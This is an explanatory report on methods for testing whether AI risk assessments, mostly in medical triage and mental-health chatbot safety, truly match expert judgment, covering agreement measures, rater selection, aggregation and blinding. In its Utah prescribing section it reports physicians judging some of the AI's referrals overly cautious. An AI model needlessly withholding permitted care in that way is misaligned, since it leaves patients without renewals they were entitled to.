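# How to Validate Claims That AI Risk Assessments Match Expert Judgment

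## What it means for an AI risk assessment to match expert judgment

Risk assessment means judging how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Doctors, psychologists, probation officers and security analysts do this using trained judgment. AI systems, mostly large language models, now do some of this work, such as sorting patients by urgency, looking for signs of suicide risk in conversations and grading reports of incidents involving AI. Developers often claim that such a system's ratings match those of human experts. Validating this claim means testing it in a way that could show it to be false. In this report, the *AI assessor* is the system under test, including its exact model version and prompt (the written instructions it runs on). A *case* is one thing to assess, such as a patient record or an incident report, and a *rater* is any person or AI system that assesses cases.

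Suppose a company sells a triage tool, a program that asks people about their symptoms and tells them how soon they need care, and advertises that it "agrees with clinicians 90% of the time". A hospital considering the tool learns little from this. The clinicians could be five emergency physicians or one nurse on the company's payroll, and they may have seen the tool's answer before forming their own view. The hospital also doesn't know how often clinicians agree with one another on the same patients (the *human baseline*). Agreement of 90% is poor if clinicians agree with one another on 98% of patients, but surprisingly high if they agree on only 70%. The remaining 10% could be healthy people whom the tool sends to hospital, or people having heart attacks whom it sends home.

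Even in a careful test, how often an AI agrees with experts depends on how one defines agreement. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested an assistant made by Verily Health on 772 synthetic cases. Physicians sorted the cases into urgent, nonurgent and self-care without seeing the assistant's output. Their most common answer served as the *reference standard*, i.e. the judgment or outcome against which one compares the AI assessor. On the 770 cases that received a level, the assistant chose the same one 84% of the time. On the same cases, agreement is 94% if one considers only whether the patient needs immediate care, and more than 99% if a miss by one level counts as agreement. On the 409 cases where all five physicians agreed, the exact match was 98%. Yet the assistant failed its test because it gave too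 low a level to 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), which exceeded the 5% limit fixed in advance.

The mix of cases also affects the agreement figure. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy on written cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50%, which is the *base rate*, the share of cases that are high-risk in truth or by the reference standard. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* found that the best of seven models from 2025 matched the treating physicians' triage level for 61.7% of 39,375 real patients at a Greek hospital. This does not show that those models were worse than Verily's assistant, since the patients, the scale and the reference standard all differed.

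### The forms a risk assessment takes

What counts as agreement depends first on what the AI assessor produces. The simplest output is a category with no natural order. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that assigns each AI incident report to one of seven domains, such as discrimination or malicious use. Two raters either pick the same domain or they don't, so the share of exact matches is a sensible measure.

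The MIT system also scores how severe the harm was on an ordered scale. If an expert gives a 1, an AI score of 2 is a smaller error than a 4, but a count of exact matches treats both as equally wrong. MIT therefore adds a coefficient that penalises large gaps more heavily than small ones. Raters also need a shared *rubric*, or written scoring guide, because without one, two raters who both give a 3 may mean different things.

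Probabilities need different comparisons. If an expert puts a patient's risk of suicide at 1% and an AI assessor puts it at 4%, they differ by three percentage points, the same gap as between 50% and 53%, but the AI's estimate is four times the expert's. An AI assessor can also rank patients exactly as the experts do while stating every risk at twice their figure. This is harmless if a clinic only uses the ranking to decide whom to call first, but serious if it acts on the number itself. A single case can't prove a probability wrong, so checking *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, takes many cases. If an assessor is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk will go on to suffer the harm.

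Some assessments estimate a quantity, such as the financial loss from a cyberattack. Experts' estimates can differ tenfold or more, so comparing them by ratio is usually more informative than comparing them by difference, and the range an expert considers plausible matters as much as the best guess. Researchers often obtain these ranges through *structured elicitation*, a fixed procedure for asking experts for numerical estimates and the uncertainty in them.

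Written assessments are the hardest to compare because someone must first decide when two of them count as the same. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared notes by Doctronic, the AI system made by the researchers' company, with clinicians' notes on the same 500 urgent-care encounters. The treatment plans were compatible in 99.2% of encounters. At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's in 95.4%, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The overall similarity of the notes averaged 6.1 out of 10. Someone could quote any of these figures as the degree to which the AI "matches doctors".

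That study used a language model to determine which diagnoses matched, and the model was sometimes too strict. A physician reviewed 97 pairs labeled as mismatches and found that 36 were the same diagnosis. A bigger problem is that the clinicians received the AI's notes before they saw the patient, so some of the agreement may come from clinicians following the AI. This is *circularity*, a dependence between the AI assessor and the reference standard that raises agreement regardless of the quality of the assessments. *Blinding*, or withholding information that could sway a rater, would have removed this source of circularity.

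### Four readings of "match"

People who say that an AI assessor matches experts may mean that it agrees with a *consensus label*, the single label researchers give each case by combining several experts' ratings through a vote, averaging or discussion. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate how safely a chatbot responded to a user who might be suicidal in each of 90 simulated conversations. An AI rater using the same rubric reached a *chance-corrected agreement* of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

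Or they may mean that the AI could replace one expert on a panel. A fair test of this treats the AI as one more rater alongside the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues did so, agreement was 0.76, practically the same as the 0.77 among the clinicians alone. The AI's 0.81 agreement with the majority view doesn't show that it did better than a clinician, because a majority view is less affected by individual quirks and is therefore easier to match than a single colleague's ratings.

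This second reading is only as demanding as the experts' agreement with each other. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded add-on skills for medical research agents. They gave the same rank to 37% of the skills, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. The paper nonetheless proposes that a system that comes close to this level of divergence could be a "credible surrogate rater" for a first pass. It might be, for work where that much noise is tolerable, but disagreeing with experts only as much as they disagree with each other is a very weak standard here.

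A third reading is that the AI's assessments lead to the same decisions as the experts' would. A hospital needs to know how often the AI puts a case on the wrong side of a decision threshold, and in which direction. It may not care whether the score is 8 or 9 if both lead to the same phone call. In separating cases that needed immediate care from all others, Verily's assistant had a *sensitivity* of 93% (the share of urgent cases it labelled urgent) and a *specificity* of 95% (the share of the others it labelled not urgent). Its *positive predictive value*, the share of its urgent labels that the physicians confirmed, was 96%. The positive predictive value would be lower in a population where emergencies made up less than the 53% of cases they did in this test.

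Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, again using Doctronic's AI, shows why the direction matters. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew but with only 69% of its referrals to a physician. They considered the other referrals overly cautious. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so overall agreement was about 85%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and worked from the AI's interactions with patients. The article also gives a figure of 97% for renewals that either a first or a second physician approved. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so this step could only raise the figure. For the same reason,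 these percentages don't support the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. Supporting that claim would require two physicians to review the same full set of cases.

The last reading is that the AI predicts what actually happens, such as who deteriorates or who reoffends, as accurately as experts do. Testing this requires outcome data, and an AI can meet this standard without meeting the others, or the reverse. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, set out to compare their system separately with expert consensus and with severity defined by later outcomes.

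The cases in this table are invented.

| Case | Reading that holds | Reading that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three physicians agree with one another on 98 of 100 patients. The AI agrees with their majority on 90. | Agrees with the consensus label | Could replace one expert |
| Two psychologists agree on 60 of 100 files, and the AI agrees with each of them on 60. They then discuss their differences and settle on one label per file. The AI matches 62 of those labels. | Could replace one expert | Agrees with the consensus label |
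| A score of 7 or more triggers a phone call. The AI scores every patient one point below the panel, and the panel gives nobody exactly 7. | Leads to the same decisions | Agrees with the consensus label |
| The panel sends 10 of 100 patients to hospital. All 10 prove seriously ill and nobody else does. The AI sends no one. | Agrees with the consensus label (90%) | As accurate as experts about what happens |
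| The AI and the panel make opposite calls on 20 of 100 patients. Events bear out the AI on 14 and the panel on 6. | As accurate as experts about what happens | Agrees with the consensus label |

The AI that sends no one to hospital reaches the advertised 90% agreement with the panel, but it misses every emergency and its chance-corrected agreement is zero.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable when different raters, or one rater on different days, give the same case the same rating. Validity concerns what a rating is good evidence for. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) ask whether a system assesses the property it is said to assess, whether the evidence supports the interpretation within the setting studied, and whether that support extends to the people and circumstances where the system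 will be used. Agreement between an AI assessor and experts is evidence of reliability, but it is evidence of validity only to the extent that the experts are right.

Experts are often less accurate than one would hope. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million emergency visits at 21 US hospitals and estimated that staff had assigned the wrong triage level in about a third of them and had correctly identified only 66% of critically ill patients. An AI assessor that copied those staff perfectly would agree with them 100% of the time and still miss about a third of the critically ill. It therefore matters whether a result is called agreement or accuracy. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* reports that ChatGPT gave the same triage level as emergency physicians in 85.61% of cases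 and describes this as "overall accuracy". That figure is a rate of agreement, since measuring accuracy would require independent evidence of how ill the patients were.

Adding more raters does not solve the problem if they share a fault. Mukundan and colleagues point out that several indicators may agree because they have the same institutional bias, and that arrest records reflect policing as well as offending. An AI assessor trained on those records and an expert who relies on them could agree closely about who is dangerous and both be wrong. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, had four AI judges decide whether chatbots were cautious enough when a patient's message lacked important details. The judges agreed moderately well with one another, at 0.65 after correction for chance. On a sample of 50 responses, they found enough caution in 66% to 84%, while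 two independent clinicians found it in 52% and 70%. Whether the judges were too lenient therefore depends on which clinician was right, and further agreement among the judges cannot settle that.

For some assessments, expert judgment may reasonably be considered the best standard available. Whether a chatbot's answer to a distressed user was good practice is partly a matter of professional norms, and Bentley and colleagues argue that a mental health safety benchmark must align with expert clinicians to be valid. Agreement with experts counts for more there than in a forecast of who will deteriorate. But when two of their clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so the norm is not fully settled even among people trained to apply it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists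 correlation with a known validated standard as one form of validity. An expert panel can serve as that standard only after someone has validated the panel's own judgments.

### A template for a testable claim

A claim that others can test has to name the things that the advertisement left open:

> On [cases], [AI version and prompt] produces [output] that matches [experts] in the sense of [reading], to within [margin], and this is good enough for [use].

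Verily's study specifies most of the details that a claim of matching expert judgment needs. The company locked one version of the assistant before the test, and the results apply only to that version. The physicians were board-certified, had at least eight years of practice, completed rater training (practice sessions with the grading instructions) and worked separately.

The cases should be *held-out cases*, meaning that nobody used them to write the prompt, tune the AI assessor or choose among models. MIT revised a prompt after studying where models had disagreed with its reviewers on ten incidents, then found that the best model equalled or beat the human baseline on those same ten. This is a useful pilot result, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would perform on other incidents. MIT plans to check performance on further incidents that people have reviewed.

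Evaluators have to set the margin before they collect the data. If the claim is that an AI does about as well as experts, this is a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable loss of agreement or accuracy. Patwardhan found no authoritative standard for tolerable error in remote triage of adults, so drew on related guidance and earlier studies to set limits of 5% for urgent cases rated too low, 15% for nonurgent cases rated too low and 30% for cases rated too high. The limits differ because some errors do more harm than others, which is also why a margin only makes sense for a specified use. Mukundan and colleagues recommend that an institution state in advance what it will do if the evidence falls short, such as narrowing the use or withdrawing the claim.

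With invented details, the company's sentence could become:

> Version 3.2 of the tool, with its March prompt, rates 800 consecutive adult calls to a regional nurse line as emergency, appointment or home care. None of the calls were used in development. The tool gives the same rating as the majority of five emergency physicians, who rate the calls separately and without seeing its output, in at least 90% of calls. It gives a lower rating to fewer than 5% of the calls that the physicians rate as emergencies. This is good enough for ordering the callback queue, with a nurse making the final decision on every call.

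The claim covers version 3.2 and callers like these. If the company changes the model or sells the tool to a children's hospital, the company needs to run a new test.

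## Choosing the experts and collecting their judgments

The rewritten claim compares the tool with five emergency physicians. The company still has to decide which five, what they will see and how to turn their ratings into one answer. Any of these choices could raise the tool's agreement rate without making the tool better.

### Who counts as an expert

The raters must belong to the group of experts named in the claim. Testing a claim that an AI assessor matches emergency physicians requires emergency physicians, preferably from hospitals like those that will use the tool rather than from the developer's staff. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers pay, consent and how well the raters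 represent the wider group.

The most senior people available may not give the most accurate judgments. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict quantities such as the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef, then compared 13 of the predictions with later measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Peers recommended men as experts twice as often as women, but the typical man's 80% ranges contained the true value 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the typical woman. These results are evidence against relying on reputation to choose among people with a background in the subject, but weak evidence about people without one, because most participants had already given expert advice on the reef.

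Recruiting widely makes sense when raters are estimating facts, because measurements will eventually show who was right. When professional norms help define a good answer, as with a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, the choice of raters partly determines which answer counts as right. Psychiatrists may apply a different standard from crisis counsellors or former patients.

Developers should also say whether the AI has to match a typical expert or the best one. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems do experimental research, recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, which is harder to match than the average attempt.

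### How many experts

Using one expert per case costs the least, but it leaves no human baseline. When the AI disagrees with the expert, evaluators can't tell whose judgment is unusual. With two experts per case, they can measure how often experts disagree, and with three they can usually take a majority.

When people estimate facts, adding more of them soon stops improving the result. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided their participants into eight groups, which had five to nine members each after dropouts. The average estimates of all 58 remaining participants were no better than those of the typical small group. Because about a quarter of participants had dropped out, the researchers recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people.

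For ratings on a rubric, the number depends on how consistent the raters are. Let *r* be the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The remaining share, 1 − *r*, is error. Averaging the ratings of *k* people leaves the real differences intact and divides the error by *k*, provided that the raters' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

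*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides figures to put into it. Three psychiatrists rated AI models' replies to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each of the 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors. These included the severity of potential harm, empathy, and boundaries (how clearly the reply conveyed the AI's limits and pointed to professional help). The paper measures reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which the section on measuring agreement defines.

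The paper's headline range, 0.087 to 0.295, is for ICC(2,1), the reliability of one psychiatrist rating alone. The paper also gives ICC(2,k), the reliability of the three psychiatrists' average, which ranges from 0.223 to 0.556. The 0.295 figure therefore understates the reliability of the averaged label, and entering 0.556 as *r* in the formula would count the benefit of averaging twice.

The table's figures for one and three raters come from the paper, and the rest come from the formula. Under the paper's guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

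| Factor | One rater | Three raters | Ten raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 0.70 | 14 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.49 | 32 |

Few evaluators can afford 32 psychiatrists, and averaging their judgments would be useful only if their disagreement came from random errors that cancel out.

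### Whether every expert rates every case

Jafari's three psychiatrists each rated all 360 replies on all eight factors. This takes a lot of the experts' time, but it helps an evaluator tell whether a low score reflects a strict rater or a bad reply. If each psychiatrist had rated a different third of the replies, and the strictest had received most of those about suicide, the AI models would have appeared to handle suicide worse than they did.

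Splitting the cases among experts lets a study cover more of them for the same money. This is reasonable if the evaluator assigns cases at random and has all the experts rate some of the same ones. Experts shouldn't pick their own cases, since they may avoid the hard ones. Some studies score people only on questions that match their specialty, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report this. The AI's score in those studies should come from the same questions.

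It also helps to give each expert a few cases twice, some weeks apart, because an AI assessor can't reasonably be expected to agree with an expert more closely than the expert agrees with their own earlier ratings. Jafari and colleagues didn't do this, so nobody knows how often their psychiatrists would have contradicted themselves.

### What evidence the experts see

If a physician examines a patient while the AI reads a typed summary, they may disagree because the physician noticed that the patient was grey and sweating. Giving both the same summary makes it possible to compare their judgment alone. But physicians don't normally work only from a summary, and one who has to may be easier to match. If the claim is that the AI can replace an examination, the physician should examine the patient, and the test report should state how the evidence given to the physician and the AI differed.

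Equal conditions for experts and AI systems include equal time and tools. *TasteVal* gave its researchers the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the AI systems under test, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. *Evaluation Cards* asks how developers made the human and AI conditions comparable and what differences remain.

Even experts who see identical evidence can fill in missing details differently. Jafari's psychiatrists saw a message and a reply, with no information about the user's age, history or family. One of them said that raters must picture the person receiving the reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Some of their disagreement may therefore have been about the user rather than the reply. A fuller case description would reduce this, as long as the AI gets it too.

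When experts are forecasting, the date they answer also matters. During the reef study, news of coral bleaching began to appear, and participants tended to raise their estimates of how many reefs would be affected. An AI that answered a month earlier would have been at a disadvantage. Background data can also pull experts towards past values, so Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding the data until each expert has made a first estimate.

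### What rater training gains, and what it can hide

Two clinicians using the same rubric may still understand "moderate risk" differently, so rater training teaches people to use the rubric's terms in the same way. In a 90-minute session, Jafari's psychiatrists went through the scales, discussed what each score meant, practised on replies from outside the study and talked over their differences.

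Training can also create artificial agreement. If a trainer tells raters that any reply containing a crisis line number deserves a 5, they will agree almost perfectly, even about a reply that gives the number and ignores everything the user said. An AI assessor with the same rule in its prompt will agree with them too, but this shows only that the people and the AI can follow the rule. Jafari and colleagues chose not to extend their session partly because, they argued, long discussion may lead raters to conform to the group instead of judging independently.

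A sensible compromise is to explain to the experts what the terms mean without telling them how to rate contested cases. The evaluator can have the experts rate one set of cases before training and a comparable set afterwards, then publish the agreement levels for both sets and the training materials. If agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.9, readers will want to know what the experts were told. Training also narrows the claim, because an AI that matches clinicians trained on a particular rubric, like those in the chatbot study by Bentley and colleagues, may not match clinicians who have never seen it.

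### Noise or principle

Despite their training, Jafari's psychiatrists agreed about boundaries less often than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was −0.203. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those same replies a 2.

The researchers interviewed all three raters afterwards. Rater C had reserved high scores for replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A had only required that a reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and C stressed the user's cultural context. The researchers concluded that the raters were applying different but defensible clinical frameworks.

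Disagreement was also high where mistakes could be most serious. Ratings differed from the panel's average by 0.598 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for those about ADHD. The paper's abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in its table, hallucinations are marginally higher, at 0.602. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, and reliability was low for every factor and topic.

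One interpretation of such results is that each psychiatrist perceives the true quality of a reply with some random error, and averaging their judgments cancels the errors. This is roughly what happened on the reef, where six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. However, the reef judgments were estimates of a true value, which may not exist for the quality of a reply.

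If the experts' disagreement is principled, the average of their scores may represent nobody's view. On the boundaries scale, one psychiatrist's 4 means that the reply states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted, while the other's 2 means that it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Neither psychiatrist thought the reply fit the average score of 3, which describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still somewhat too directive.

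Adding raters doesn't help here. Suppose half of all psychiatrists side with A and half with C. A panel of 100 would give a very stable average, because another panel of 100 would contain about the same mix, and the Spearman-Brown formula would show high reliability. But the panel would have precisely measured the balance of opinion in the profession without establishing whether an AI must remind people that it is an AI.

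The evidence that the experts' disagreements reflect principle rather than noise is good for boundaries and weaker elsewhere. Across all factors, expert A gave higher scores than expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in 15%, which random error wouldn't produce. But a steady gap could also mean that one expert is stricter, which an evaluator can correct for. The case for principle therefore depends heavily on the interviews, which took place after the ratings and involved only three people. Because only one person used each framework, an evaluator can't tell whether a difference comes from the framework or the person.

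Some of the disagreement may also come from the rubric. Level 4 requires a "clear role statement", and C may have read that more literally than A. If the psychiatrists had been asked separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI, they would probably have agreed almost unanimously on that and disagreed only about how much it matters. The paper also describes C as seeing the most potential for harm, because C's harm scores were the highest. But the printed rubric gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, so on that scale C rated the replies as less harmful than the other two raters did. This weakens the paper's description of C as consistently the most critical.

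Jafari and colleagues recommend checking reliability for each factor separately and averaging ratings only where it is adequate. Where it isn't, they recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they begin and that the dataset keep their ratings separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. For someone validating an AI assessor, this means reporting its agreement with each expert as well as with the consensus label, because an AI that gave every reply a 3 for boundaries would exactly match the average of A's 4s and C's 2s but never agree with either expert.

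### Whether the experts discuss their ratings

Discussion exposes mistakes, but it also lets confident or senior people sway the rest. The *Delphi* method tries to catch mistakes without that influence. Experts answer separately and usually anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stabilize. However, many Delphi studies aim for consensus, which gives experts a reason to move their answers towards the middle.

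The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that doesn't require experts to agree. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each makes a second estimate in private, and an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* uses the protocol to predict whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks.

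Discussion can help experts catch mistakes. In the reef study, one participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, then noticed the error during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The measured value was 0.14. Of the 44 people who revised any best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Group averages benefited less, and only about half of the changes brought them closer to the truth. The study also had no comparison group that revised without discussion, so looking at the questions again might have helped about as much.

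These questions had factual answers. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could settle their psychiatrists' differences, since one of them would have to give up a clinical philosophy to agree on a label. Even then, discussion can show whether someone misread the message or overlooked a sentence.

Whatever the method, the evaluator should collect independent ratings before any discussion and keep them. The human baseline has to come from these ratings, because experts who have just discussed a case will agree more than they would at work. The ratings made after discussion can supply the consensus label.

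### How to combine the ratings

A majority vote suits categories and is easy to explain, but it discards the minority view. If two clinicians see no danger and a third notices that the patient has been giving away possessions, the label is "no danger". For a screening tool, it may be better to use the most severe rating, though this will cause more false alarms. On a numerical scale, the mean reflects how far apart the experts' ratings are, while the median keeps one extreme rating from dominating.

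Combining ranges takes more care. Suppose one expert puts a loss at $1 million to $3 million and another at $7 million to $9 million. Averaging the endpoints gives $4 million to $6 million, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a range of roughly $1 million to $9 million. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the reef data and found that averaging endpoints made the groups overconfident. The groups' 90% ranges typically contained 77% of the true values with averaged endpoints, compared with 85% with averaged distributions.

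All these methods count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. One score measures calibration, i.e. whether the true answers fall below, between and above the stated values as often as they should. Another measures how informative the expert is, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving a very wide range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

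*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the analysts scored both on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which favors performance weights. When they set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their advantage came from much narrower ranges, and their calibration on the new questions was slightly worse than that of equal weights.

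A later study, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), looked at single best guesses, drawing on 530 experts and 580 test questions. Its 2019 manuscript reports that taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 58% over averaging the experts' medians. Taking the median of the equal-weighted distribution improved them by 29%, so half the gain came from asking experts for their uncertainty and using all of it.

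Cooke invented the method and is an author of both studies. Other researchers have reached less favourable results. According to Colson and Cooke's review, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. In both analyses, the researchers removed one question at a time, set the weights using the other questions, and then predicted the missing answer.

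Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased, and give the example of a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, so they deserve equal weight. Removing one tails result makes the expert who favours heads look better, and that expert gets four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the removed result it has to predict is tails. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that performance weighting is dependable. In one of their own 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analysts used to set the weights.

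On the reef data, performance weighting gave somewhat narrower ranges with about the same calibration, but the test reused the questions used to set the weights. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that it isn't guaranteed elsewhere. They also struggled to find suitable questions whose answers would be known within three to six months. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the method as fairly demanding.

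Performance weighting is most promising where outcomes arrive regularly. A hospital that wants a panel to forecast readmissions could test the panelists on recently discharged patients. A panel judging whether a chatbot respected its boundaries has no known outcomes to base the weights on. Performance weighting also changes the claim, because an AI that matches the weighted panel matches the best forecasters among the experts, who may be one or two people. A developer who uses it should therefore also publish the AI's agreement with the unweighted panel.

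## Blinding the experts and the people who compare assessments

Experts who work separately may still be influenced by things other than the case, such as the AI's answer or who they think wrote an assessment. Blinding hides the AI's answer and the writer's identity from them, but readers often can't tell whether a study used it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models. Of these, 41 reported blinding, 20 did not use it, and 80 gave no information about it.

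### Two blinded designs

In *independent rating*, experts assess the cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the evaluator then compares the two sets of ratings. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had a human panel and ChatGPT-o3 separately rate the risk that flaws in 50 clinical trials had distorted their results. The AI rated 34% of the trials as high-risk and the panel 22%. The median chance-corrected agreement between the two was 0.33. This design shows how often the AI and the experts agree and which is stricter, but not who is right or whether the panel would have accepted the AI's ratings after reading its reasons.

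In *source-hidden grading*, the AI and several people assess the same cases, and other experts grade the assessments without knowing who wrote them. This suits cases with more than one good answer, since a grader can accept an assessment that differs from their own. But a grader may also accept a well-argued assessment that they would never have reached alone, so if graders accept 80% of an AI's assessments, the AI doesn't necessarily agree with experts 80% of the time. The acceptance rate also means little unless the same graders have judged human assessments of the same cases.

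### The MYCIN evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) is an early model for hiding the source of assessments from graders. MYCIN was a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics using knowledge drawn largely from infectious disease specialists. An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because the graders weren't blinded and disagreed about the best treatment.

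For the new test, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult and varied cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put all ten prescriptions for each case in a standard format and random order. They sent these to eight evaluators, specialists at other institutions who had published on meningitis. The evaluators didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They wrote their own recommendation for each case, then graded each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

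| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases where most graders accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists, average of five | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

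MYCIN's score of 65% was good for these cases and graders, though it would have looked poor without the human scores for comparison. But MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The paper's significance test shows that the ten prescribers differed from one another, which doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. The results support the more modest claim that, on ten cases, specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions about as acceptable as those of Stanford's experts.

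Acceptability also differs from effectiveness. The lowest-rated faculty member received ratings in the top two categories only 42.5% of the time, but never missed a treatable pathogen.

The graders received the ten prescriptions with the case summary, so they could have read the prescriptions before writing their own. A modern evaluator could prevent this by sending the prescriptions only after the graders have submitted their recommendations. This would produce independent ratings as well as grades.

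### What to hide, and from whom

| Person or system | What to hide |
|---|---|
| Experts who supply the reference ratings | The AI's output, other experts' ratings, what happened afterwards |
| Experts or AI systems that grade finished assessments | Who or what wrote each one, the model's identity, other graders' scores, what happened afterwards |
| Anyone who decides whether two assessments match | Which one is the AI's |
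| Editors who put assessments into a common format | The source, as far as possible |
| Analysts | Which group is the AI's, until they have decided which cases to exclude and how to analyse the rest |

The first thing to hide from the experts is the AI's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who see it before forming their own view tend to defer to it. Outcomes also need to be hidden, because a psychiatrist who knows that a patient later died by suicide may see warning signs in notes that would otherwise have seemed ordinary. MYCIN's case summaries stopped before treatment began, so they did not reveal how the patients fared.

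The choice of cases can also reveal the AI's answer. If experts only receive conversations that the AI flagged as dangerous, they will soon realise that it flagged every one. Mixing in conversations it didn't flag solves this problem and also lets the evaluator find dangerous cases the AI missed.

### How an "AI" label changes ratings

*Do as AI say* gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not. The best-qualified raters may therefore need blinding most, though this is only one experiment.

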